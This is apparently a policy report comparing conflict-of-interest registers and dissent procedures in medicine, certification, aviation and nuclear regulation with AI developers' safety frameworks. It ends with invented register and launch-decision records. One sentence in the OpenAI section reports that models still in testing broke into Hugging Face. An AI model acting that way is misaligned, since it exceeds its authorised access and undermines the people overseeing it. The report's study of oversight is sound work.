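42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F sets the conflict-of-interest rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The rules apply to anyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the research, and cover the interests of their spouses and dependent children. A researcher must disclose an interest in a listed company if it relates to her work and her income from the company over the past year plus the value of her shares exceeds $5,000. If the company is unlisted, she must disclose related income above $5,000 or any related shares. She discloses these interests when applying for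 funds, updates the disclosure every year, and reports any new interest within 30 days.

An official at the university then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, the university must write a management plan and report the conflict to the funding agency before spending the money. The report names the researcher and the company, gives the type of interest and its value range, and explains how the interest relates to the project. It also describes the researcher's role, the conditions of the plan and how the university will monitor compliance. For senior researchers, the university must publish the main facts about the conflict or provide them within five business days of a request.

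These are the most useful fields in any of the regimes because they connect a person's interest to a piece of work and to a remedy. But the university decides whether a conflict exists, and it may be reluctant to restrict a researcher who brings in large grants. The rules also cover only investigators' interests, so in the Gelsinger case they would have covered the institute director's stake in the company but not the university's.

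The Food and Drug Administration's rules, 21 CFR Part 54, apply when a company asks the agency to approve a drug or medical device. For each clinical investigator in the relevant studies, the company must either certify that the investigator had no disclosable interest or describe the interest and the steps taken to reduce bias. Disclosable interests include:

- pay that depends on the study's result
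- a patent or similar right in the product
- more than $50,000 of shares in a listed sponsor, or any shares in an unlisted one
- more than $25,000 in other payments from the sponsor, apart from the costs of the study.

The thresholds for shares and other payments apply during the study and for a year afterwards. The FDA can audit the investigator's data, ask for further analysis or another study, or refuse to rely on the study. But its reviewers usually receive the disclosure after the study is over, when it is too late to change who chose the patients or measured their progress.

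Open Payments, a database run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, collects reports from makers of drugs and medical devices on what they give to doctors, teaching hospitals and some other health professionals. The law originally exempted payments under $10 unless a recipient's total for the year exceeded $100, and both amounts rise with inflation. Anyone can look up the recipient, company, date, amount and purpose of a payment. The database does not show which prescriptions or research judgements a payment might have affected.

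The three systems can record different interests for the same person. A doctor running a federally funded trial might own $30,000 of shares in the listed company that makes the drug, and have earned $20,000 in consulting fees from the company that year. She must disclose both interests to her university, though neither exceeds the FDA's thresholds. Open Payments will show the fees but not the shares, because it leaves out holdings in listed companies.

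The great advantage of Open Payments over the other two is that recipients do not have to remember or admit to anything. An AI developer could gain the same advantage by using its own payroll and share records. It already knows which employees own its shares, how many they own and when they can sell, so it has little reason to ask them. It would still need declarations about outside work, family members' interests and shares in rivals.

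### Certification bodies

A certification body checks whether the way an organisation manages something, such as quality or information security, meets a published standard, and the organisation pays for the check. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for certification bodies, describes this payment as a potential threat to impartiality.

The standard requires a certification body to continually identify, analyse and document risks from conflicts of interest. The analysis covers ownership, finances, contracts, staff and marketing. For each threat, the body must demonstrate how it removes or reduces the risk, and document any that remains. Its top management must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The body must also consult interested parties, such as its clients' customers or consumer groups.

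The standard lists four kinds of threat, of which self-interest is the best known. Self-review arises when people check their own work, familiarity when they trust a client too readily, and intimidation when they fear the consequences of an unwelcome finding. An AI tester who helped design a safeguard has a self-review problem when she tests it, even if she owns no shares. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, any colleagues who feared the same treatment would have faced an intimidation threat, whether or not the dismissals were justified. A register limited to financial interests would include neither threat.

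Some relationships rule out certification altogether. A certification body may not certify its own wholly owned subsidiary, for example, however carefully it documents the relationship. An AI developer that assesses its own model is in much the same position. By the standard's logic, the developer could keep a register of its testers' interests and use their results, but could not present their approval as an independent certificate.

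The system's weakness is that the certification body analyses the threats to its own impartiality, and the managers who decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable depend on clients' fees. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can inspect the documents, but the people who rely on the certificate normally don't see them.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who records what | Financial threshold | Who reads it | Main gap |
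|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK investment firms (SYSC 10.1) | Firm records kinds of activity that could harm clients | None | Senior managers; the FCA on inspection; clients, as a last resort | No entry for each decision |
| US rating agencies (Rule 17g-5) | Agency discloses types of conflict and its procedures; some conflicts banned | 10% of net revenue from one client; $25 in minor gifts | SEC and the public | Borrowers may still pay for their ratings |
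| US federally funded research (42 CFR Part 50) | Researcher declares interests; university reports conflicts and management plans | $5,000; any shares in an unlisted company | University, funding agency and, for senior researchers, the public | Leaves out the university's own interests |
| US drug and device approval (21 CFR Part 54) | Applicant certifies or discloses investigators' interests | $50,000 in listed shares; $25,000 in other payments; any unlisted shares | FDA reviewers | Usually arrives after the study |
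| Open Payments | Companies report payments to health professionals and hospitals | Originally $10, or $100 a year | Anyone | Does not identify the judgement affected |
| Certification bodies (ISO/IEC 17021-1) | Body documents threats, remedies and remaining risk | None | Top management and accreditation bodies | Body judges its own threats |

### What an AI developer could copy

The medical thresholds would help little in choosing which AI employees to watch. The head of testing's $2 million of shares is 400 times the Public Health Service's limit and 40 times the FDA's limit for listed shares. If the developer were unlisted, a single share would count under both sets of rules, and almost every employee would be in the register. The ranges used in the medical reports are more useful. Above $100,000 they rise in steps of $50,000, which is precise enough to distinguish a junior tester from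 an executive without publishing anyone's exact wealth.

An entry for the head of testing, combining the medical fields with the certification standard's remaining risk, might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry, assessed on January 12 and last updated on March 3 |
|---|---|
| Person and role | Head of testing; recommends when testing is complete |
| Judgements affected | Results of biological-weapons tests, and requests for more time |
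| Financial interest | Company shares worth $2.00–2.05 million at the last employee sale; next sale in May |
| Other threats | Reports to an executive whose bonus depends on launches; helped design one of the safeguards under test |
| Possible effect | A 5% fall in the share price after a delay would cost her about $100,000 |
| Who could be harmed | The public, if the company releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon |
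| Measures | An assessor without shares repeats part of her tests; another team tests the safeguard she helped design |
| Who checks the measures | Board safety committee, before each launch |
| Remaining risk | She still chooses most of the tests; the committee accepted this on January 12 |
| Next review | Within a year, or within 30 days of a new share grant, bonus or change of post |
| Related decisions | March 3: executives refused three more weeks of testing |

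The last field links the register to the decision records, a link that SYSC 10.1 does not require. After the March decision, the company would add it to the register with its own date and leave the January assessment unchanged. An auditor could then check what the committee knew about the head of testing's interests before the executives overruled her team.

The medical rules suit safety testing better than release decisions. They protect the design, conduct and reporting of research, which includes testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon but not deciding whether to release the model. The executives who make that decision need separate entries in the register, covering their bonuses, share sales and promises to customers. Repeating measurements cannot remedy their conflicts, because their decision is not a measurement.

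The largest difference between these fields and AI development is whom the rules protect. An investment firm owes its duty to clients it can name. If it cannot manage a conflict, it can disclose the conflict to the client, who may accept the risk or go elsewhere. Patients can refuse to join a trial, and other scientists can repeat an experiment they distrust. A business customer could likewise read about an AI developer's conflicts and decline to buy its model. But if somebody used the model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have been customers. Reading a disclosure, however candid, would not have protected them, and no customer could have consented on their behalf.

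Whatever disclosure does for a client, it cannot transfer the risk to a public that has had no chance to refuse it, so an AI developer that published its whole register would still have to manage every conflict in it. The FDA's system suggests a better use for disclosed interests, because the agency can respond to them by demanding more evidence or setting the study aside. Similarly, an AI developer's register would need to be read by someone who owned no shares in the company and could order more tests or stop a launch.

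## How aviation, nuclear regulation and spaceflight record pressure and dissent

A conflict register could show that an AI developer's head of testing reports to an executive whose bonus depends on launches, but not that the executive phoned her and asked her to settle for one more week of testing instead of three. An auditor could learn of that call, or of a tester's objection, only if somebody had reported or recorded it. Aircraft makers, the US nuclear regulator and NASA all employ staff to judge the safety of their own products, decisions or missions, and all three have procedures for reporting pressure or disagreement.

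### Employees who certify their employer's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of new airliners in the United States but leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company sets up a unit of its own staff to approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. Its unit has over 1,000 people, according to the FAA's 2024 *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

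A unit member doing this work represents the FAA and must act independently of the company. The company must give her enough authority to do the job and prevent her other duties or any other interference from affecting it. But it also pays her salary and decides whether to promote her. The case for delegation is that a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. An AI developer's testers likewise know its models best, but they usually have no regulator to represent, so they have less protection than Boeing's unit members if an executive pressures them.

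### Boeing's survey of undue pressure

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and weak oversight by the FAA.

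Business Jet Traveler reported that the committee also found "inherent conflicts of interest" in Boeing's relationship with the FAA. Several unit members had failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. One raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. The FAA would not have learned of those concerns from a list of the unit members' shareholdings.

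In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Over 520 people took part. Of the respondents who represented the FAA, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. If 520 people answered the question, about 200 had felt undue pressure, about 160 of them repeatedly.

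These figures describe what people perceived, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply. The survey also covered the whole unit, so the 39% does not measure pressure on MAX work alone. In their comments, respondents mentioned the confusion of representing the FAA while also serving as Boeing's technical experts, heavy workloads, and tight schedules, which can put pressure on an assessor even if no manager threatens her.

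DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the investigation, told colleagues that 29% of the survey's respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, emphasised in his testimony that 97% understood how to report it. The two figures are compatible, since an employee may know how to report pressure and still expect a complaint to damage her career.

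### A warning without a proper answer

On June 9, 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme to warn that exhausted staff and schedule pressure were leading people to bypass established processes. He recommended stopping the production line temporarily. The programme head replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but Pierson had to wait more than five weeks for a meeting. According to Pierson's later testimony, he said at the meeting that the military would stop in such circumstances, and the programme head answered that the military was "not a profit-making organization".

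Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to Muilenburg, then to Boeing's lawyers, and on February 19, 2019, to every member of the board. According to Pierson, none of the directors ever replied. The second crash came less than three weeks after his letter to the board, and shareholders later sued the directors.

The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash. His emails are still useful to an investigator because they show who received his warning, when, and what he wanted done. They don't show why Boeing kept the line running. The programme head wrote in July that he was already taking action, but listed no measures. A procedure for handling dissent would have required him to give reasons that somebody else could check.

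### Reporting interference after the crashes

The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on unit members, according to Claims Journal (2020). In 2019 Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, and later recommended it to unit members as an additional way to report undue pressure. In 2021 the company separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and business divisions. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser with whom unit members could raise concerns about their work.

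In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required an expert panel to review whether companies such as Boeing could be trusted with delegated decisions. The panel began work in March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews.

The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Some engineers officially had new supervisors but still reported to their old ones. Company supervisors who influenced engineers' pay and careers also took part in the annual audits of their work for the FAA. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had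 not requested.

At Boeing, a manager who decided on pay and promotions might also have to investigate a safety report from his own team, which made some employees hesitate to report anything. Many distrusted the promise of anonymity in Speak Up, the company's reporting system, and preferred to tell their manager. The panel observed that employees raised most concerns this way, but it could not verify that managers recorded and resolved them systematically. An auditor who counted only Speak Up reports would therefore miss most concerns.

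Boeing's executives also had little financial reason to fix this. The FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual incentive award for 2022. A conflict register would record this incentive, but staff reports would be needed to learn how it affected managers' behavior.

Manufacturers can also put pressure on the regulator. The House investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). FAA staff told the 2024 panel about other cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the unit member, without consulting either. A record of only the company's internal overrides would omit these cases.

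The panel relied mainly on interviews, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. One panel member managed the FAA office that certifies Boeing's aircraft, so he was helping to assess a system in which he worked. The panel still criticised both Boeing and the FAA. In the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for the Design* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations, including one for an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust.

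### The nuclear regulator's procedure for dissent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American nuclear power plants. It does not sell electricity, but it has an institutional interest in defending its past decisions. Its staff can formally object to a draft document through the Non-Concurrence Process, or to a settled agency position by filing a Differing Professional Opinion.

The NRC (2023) directive sets out the steps for a Differing Professional Opinion:

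1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with her supervisor or the managers responsible, unless circumstances prevent it. Nobody has to keep a written record of these talks.
2. She files a form describing the agency's position, her own view, the safety significance of the issue and the likely consequences if the agency rejects her view. She can also propose members for the review panel.
3. A programme manager checks within about 10 business days that the issue qualifies, and may spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement. If the employee accepts one and withdraws the filing, the case closes.
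4. Otherwise, a panel of NRC experts with no involvement in the issue reviews it and writes a report.
5. The head of the relevant office or region, or a deputy, considers the panel's report and sends the employee a decision with reasons.
6. If she appeals, that official writes a statement on the disputed points. The agency's executive director then decides the appeal, or the commissioners do so if the office reports directly to them.

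The employee must meanwhile carry out any work the final decision requires, even if she still disagrees. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file on her behalf, although a freedom-of-information request might reveal her name. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal. An AI developer that copied this rule would deny an appeal to outside testers, who may have the least to lose from a delay.

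The NRC aims to decide a case within 135 business days and an appeal within 77. Together they could take 42 weeks, but the test team in the launch meeting wanted only three. Senior officials can act sooner if a filing appears to raise an immediate danger to the public. For most launches, though, an AI developer would need something closer to the Non-Concurrence Process, so that objections reached the executives before they decided. The longer procedure would suit disputes over a testing method or risk threshold that the company expected to use again.

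### What a case file contains

One case began with a complaint about how the NRC planned to close a long-running reactor safety issue. In November Leeds, who ran the NRC office responsible for reactors, appointed three people to examine it (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Leeds 2008). The case went to appeal, and he submitted a statement on it the following July. The NRC (2010) publicly released a file containing the panel's appointment and the appeal memos, all dated, so readers can follow the dispute through the agency without relying on anyone's memory.

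They can also see how much influence the managers had. In 2008 the official who appointed the panel later gave his views on the appeal. Under the 2023 directive, the decision-maker still helps establish the panel, together with the programme manager, the head of the enforcement office and the employee who filed.

Critics have complained about the choice of reviewers. An NRC employee named Pruett challenged the agency's decision to let the Palo Verde plant keep running for weeks without one of its emergency diesel generators. *NRC's Decision Making*, a critical account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that the review panel included one of his candidates and three members chosen by management. A majority sided with management, but this does not prove that the panel was biased, since management may have been right. The panel also made 18 observations about the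 agency's process and recommended clearer guidance for the unusual kind of split request that the plant's owner had submitted.

In another case, the dissenter thought the NRC had been too strict. After inspectors cited the Cooper nuclear plant for five violations in 2017, an employee argued that no regulatory requirement applied to the issues. The panel agreed with him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. An AI developer's procedure should similarly accept objections from people who think the testers have exaggerated a risk. If it accepted only calls for more caution, executives could reasonably dismiss it as a way to delay launches.

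### Why the number of filings is a poor measure

The NRC has published charts of how many objections staff filed each year, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Harrison (2018) concluded in an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. If they fell from ten a year to two, managers might have become better at settling disagreements early, or staff might have given up. Many of the people Harrison interviewed said that even a procedure that never changed a decision could be worthwhile because it guaranteed employees a formal response.

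Harrison collected over 400 concerns about the two NRC procedures from interviews, written comments and earlier assessments. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not confirm or refute the others. Harrison explained that some employees might not file again because they did not trust the process to reach an appropriate decision, and others because they expected it to harm them.

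The NRC had long known about this fear. In 2002, a review panel recommended a right of appeal and steps to minimise fear of retaliation, according to NRC slides (2002). In 2018, the agency was still studying reprisals and their chilling effect on staff. Its 2023 directive prohibits retaliation and tells managers to make sure that performance appraisals do not penalise anyone for taking part. But a manager can still punish a dissenter without mentioning the dissent, for instance by giving the next interesting project to someone else.

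Harrison also compared the NRC with other organisations, including the US Food and Drug Administration's centre for evaluating drugs, where a decision-maker who rejects a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. An AI developer could require the same for every override. The drug centre's staff survey results also improved after it made differing opinions more visible. Staff who see that a colleague objected and kept her job have some evidence that they can do the same.

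### NASA's separate technical authority

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA afterwards set up a technical authority responsible for engineering and safety standards, separate from the programme managers who keep missions on schedule and within budget. NASA staff can also use a formal dissent procedure to take a disagreement to more senior managers.

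The separation gives someone outside the programme a say in the decision, as well as recording any disagreement. If an AI developer adopted it, the executive in charge of a launch could still set the date, but a senior assessor outside the launch team would have to agree that a month of testing was enough. If the assessor refused, the dispute would go to someone above them both, and the company would have a record of each side's case.

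The institutional conflict would remain. The separation would do little good if the technical authority depended on the programme for her budget or promotion, so she would need separate funding and a separate line of management. Preferably, she would also hold no shares.

According to Harrison, NASA lets staff submit differing views anonymously and has an ombudsman, but its only measure of how well its dissent programme works comes from questions in its safety culture surveys. Surveys can at least reach people who would never file a dissent.

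### Combining the records

Each kind of record could tell an auditor something about the March launch decision that a register of financial interests would leave out.

| Record | What it could add | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report of undue pressure | On March 2 an executive asked the head of testing to request one week instead of three | Pressure that she was afraid to report |
| Formal dissent | Why a tester thought the results were still rising, and why the executives rejected her argument | Objections that she dropped after an informal talk |
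| Override memo | The executives' reasons for refusing three weeks | A request that the testers had already cut to one week |
| Anonymous staff survey | How many testers felt pressure or feared reporting it | Who applied the pressure, and to which decision |

The survey is useful mainly as a check on the other records. Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 assessors say in a survey that they felt undue pressure during the past year, but the company has received only two reports. Some of the 40 may have felt too little pressure to report it, and several may be describing the same incident. Even so, an auditor would have good reason to interview staff before concluding from the two reports that pressure is rare.

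The comparison also makes it harder for a company to look good by discouraging complaints. If managers frightened people into silence, the number of reports would fall, but more people would probably admit to fear in the survey. This works only if staff believe the survey is anonymous. Boeing could survey more than 500 people at once, whereas an AI developer may have only a handful of specialists testing its models for biological weapons risks. In a team of six, a comment about one experiment could easily identify its author. An outside body could collect the answers, combine them with those of other teams, and give the company only the totals.

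A formal dissent is harder to keep anonymous, because the technical details that make an objection convincing often reveal who wrote it. After the dismissals at OpenAI, a tester there might well have decided not to risk filing one. A developer could reduce the risk of retaliation by having someone outside the tester's line of management receive the objection, and by requiring independent approval before anyone dismissed her, moved her or cut her pay in the following year. The approval would create another dated record, so an auditor could compare its date with that of her dissent.

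## What AI developers record about safety decisions, and what a fuller record would contain

An auditor looking into the March launch decision would first need to know whose approval the company's rules required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published such rules. These rules differ in how easily she could find out that the testers had asked for more time and the executives had refused. None requires the company to record what the decision-makers stood to gain.

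### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. The company documents the reports that reach the group and the group's conclusions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary.

The leadership does not have to write down why it rejected a recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises a written justification, but this fills only part of the gap, because the justification could be convincing without mentioning that the group had wanted three more weeks.

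According to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI put all its safety governance under the group in 2025. The group's chair had worked at the company for five years, and its leaders were to rotate after one-year terms. A company spokesperson said that rotation would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation also means that a chair may return to ordinary work after a year and report to an executive whose launch she opposed. A decision record should therefore name the chair at the time, and the register should note her next role.

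OpenAI's advisory group may not see every safety decision. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, but the resulting judgements only "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The earlier stages matter because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Unless the record shows whether the group saw a judgement, an auditor could mistake a lack of objections for approval.

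OpenAI employees can report suspected violations of the framework under a company policy on raising concerns, and the company promises to track and investigate the reports. A tester who thinks that executives followed the rules but reached the wrong conclusion has no violation to report, and the framework does not provide anything like the nuclear regulator's dissent procedures for raising that disagreement.

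The revision of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August may add them. Much of the current text dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Until the new version takes effect, each decision record should state which rules the company applied.

### Who should have the last word

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the advisory group. This would deal with the most visible conflict of interest, because executives usually have the most to gain from a launch. If they can reject unwelcome advice without giving reasons, a pattern of rejections can go unnoticed.

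There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with executives. Somebody has to weigh the risk of a launch against the harm of a delay, and the advisory group may know little about the harm of a delay. Boards, courts and regulators can question or punish a named executive more easily than a committee. The group's members also work for the company, so giving them the decision would leave the institutional conflict of interest in place. Executives who wanted a launch would then have more reason to influence the group, and auditors could no longer count how often executives overrode its advice.

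A one-way rule would meet most of these objections. Executives could delay a model that the group had approved, but would need approval from the board's safety committee to release one against the group's advice. They would still be responsible for proposing the release. OpenAI's committee can already halt a launch, but under this rule it would have to decide each disputed case and could not let a release go ahead by doing nothing.

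### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the main document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

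The board and the trust therefore see what staff thought was wrong with the assessment, which is more than many boards learn, but normally only after the decision. The company needs their approval for the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk rival models already pose.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, so the March launch could fall between two of them. A significantly more capable model would get its own risk analysis, but the analysis would not have to mention a refused request for more testing. For some models used only inside the company, Anthropic must explain in its next Risk Report how it decided to deploy them and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The same review would be useful for public launches.

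Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several jobs that could conflict. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves launches under it and receives reports that the company has broken it. The policy addresses some of these conflicts by letting staff report, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to document each report and the findings, protect the person who made it, and update the board every quarter. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

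The company has disclosed some violations itself. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the risk from both to be minimal. The second lapse is more worrying, because such tests can make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule covers only people who review its Risk Reports for outside organisations. These reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family member, partner or housemate who works there. The policy sets no similar rule for the experts who draft the report or the two people who approve it. Immediately banning them from owning shares would be impractical, but Anthropic could ask them about the same interests and relationships and record the answers.

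Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also contains a review of one of the report's risk assessments, written by Claude, the company's AI model. This resembles the self-review problem in certification. Claude owns no shares in the company, but it belongs to the same family as the models being assessed, so a common flaw could affect both the risk and the review.

### A threshold that moved

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to follow a judgement through published documents. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as otherwise expected, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic reworded the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarified that a constant overall pace would not count, even if progress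 would have been much slower without AI.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. The next day, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

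As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. Even so, a reader must compare a policy, a Risk Report, an outside review, a system card and a prospectus to find out what Anthropic believed and when. A decision record would give the date the company changed its view and the evidence that persuaded it. It would also show how the definition in force before July would have classified the same models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in how investors took the news. That interest could have favoured either answer, because reaching the threshold signals both danger and technical success.

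### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company prepares a safety case, and one of its governance bodies must find the case adequate before the model's general release. Published versions assign this work to internal councils and do not name an official who is accountable for the result.

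The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended a clear line of authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. In the launch case, the auditor could ask for the safety case and read its evidence, but she could not tell from the published rules who had refused the three weeks. The framework has no procedure for handling the financial interests of the people who write or approve safety cases.

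### What the law requires

Company policies like these became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. The resulting laws require developers to document a lot about risk but very little about conflicts of interest.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose risks on a large scale. The report must contain:

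- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

Developers must also keep track of their key decisions on assessing and reducing these risks, which is the closest any of the three regimes comes to requiring a decision record. But a company could describe how it reached its decision ("the executive committee considered the test results and approved release") without saying who objected or who owned shares.

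The code calls for developers to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign it gives of such a culture is that the staff who assess risks have enough independence, and suitable incentives, to judge them without bias. Another is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns. A developer could satisfy the first by paying its testers in cash, but the code does not require it to list the form of each person's pay.

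California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Before releasing a new model, they must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments publicly and describe any part outsiders played. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

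A developer must follow its published framework, so it matters which document contains its promises. Anthropic has a framework for legal compliance that is separate from its scaling policy. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the legal document is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has disputed parts of Calvin's wider criticism. If Calvin is right on this point, an auditor should also check an internal deployment against the scaling policy, because she would learn little from checking it against the legal document alone.

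SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The company must update the employee monthly on its response and inform its officers and directors of the reports at least quarterly. A tester who only thought that a month of testing was too short might not qualify, because she would be reporting a doubt about the evidence rather than a danger or violation.

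New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original version would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendments brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act requires a published framework and a report on each new model, and provides for a state office to oversee developers, but it gives staff no reporting channel comparable to California's.

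Under all three regimes, a developer could document its risks thoroughly and still never record that the executive who approved a launch would receive a bonus for it. Lawmakers could fix this by adding one item to the reports developers already prepare. The EU code's description of how the company made its decision, for example, could include each participant's interests and how the company handled them. Regulators could receive the details in confidence, since the public needs to know the value of an executive's shares less than whether somebody independent has checked her interests.

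### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A disagreement at OpenAI shows what can happen when nobody writes down a simple decision. In 2023 OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. That autumn OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of its main model.

In her 2025 book *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey reported that Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the board's review. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who did not confirm it. OpenAI's directors heard about the episode, among other complaints about Altman, before they briefly removed him in November 2023. It came up again in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, more than two years after the model's release.

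Altman may have misstated what the lawyers told him, or misunderstood a remark about something else. Another lawyer may have given an informal opinion that the top lawyer never heard about. The public accounts also don't establish whether the rules required a review, which depended on whether a faster version of an existing model counted as a new one. A two-line note could have settled most of this at the time: "GPT-4 Turbo does not need review because the rule covers only new models. Advice from [name], [date]." Murati could then have asked the named lawyer, and the directors could have judged whether the interpretation made sense.

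Hagey also reported an earlier case in which a record did help. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Murati had no such documents and had to rely on people's memories.

The dispute suggests that the company's list of safety decisions should also include any decision that a model needs no review, particularly because nobody will produce other paperwork for it.

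### A decision record for the March launch

The following record adds some invented details to the launch case. The company had told customers in January that it would launch on March 10.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | On the hardest set of biology questions, the model scored 35% with the first way of asking, 48% with the second and 61% with the third (February 24). The threshold for stronger protections is 70%. Other results were well below their thresholds |
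| Recommendation before commercial input | February 27: the testers need three more weeks to find out where the scores level off |
| Attempts to change it | March 2: the head of product asked for a request of one week; the head of testing refused |
| Interests | Chief executive: shares worth about $200 million. Head of product: shares, and a $400,000 bonus if the model launches by March 31. Head of testing: shares worth $2.00–2.05 million. Objecting tester: shares worth $150,000–200,000 |
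| Deadline and rival releases | Three more weeks would move the launch to March 31. A rival released a similar model on February 20; its safeguards are unknown |
| Rule changes | February 12: the chief executive raised the threshold from 60% to 70% because the questions had become easier. Under the old rule, this model would need stronger protections |
| Dissent | March 3, a tester: "Each new way of asking has added 13 points. One more gain like that takes us to 74%." |
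| Decision | March 3, chief executive: launch on March 10 and continue testing. This overrides the testers' recommendation |
| Reasons | Specialists took two weeks to find the third way of asking, so a novice is unlikely to find it; filters block most such questions; the company can restrict the model within a day |
| What would change the decision | A score of 70% or more |
| Review | March 24, by the board's safety committee |

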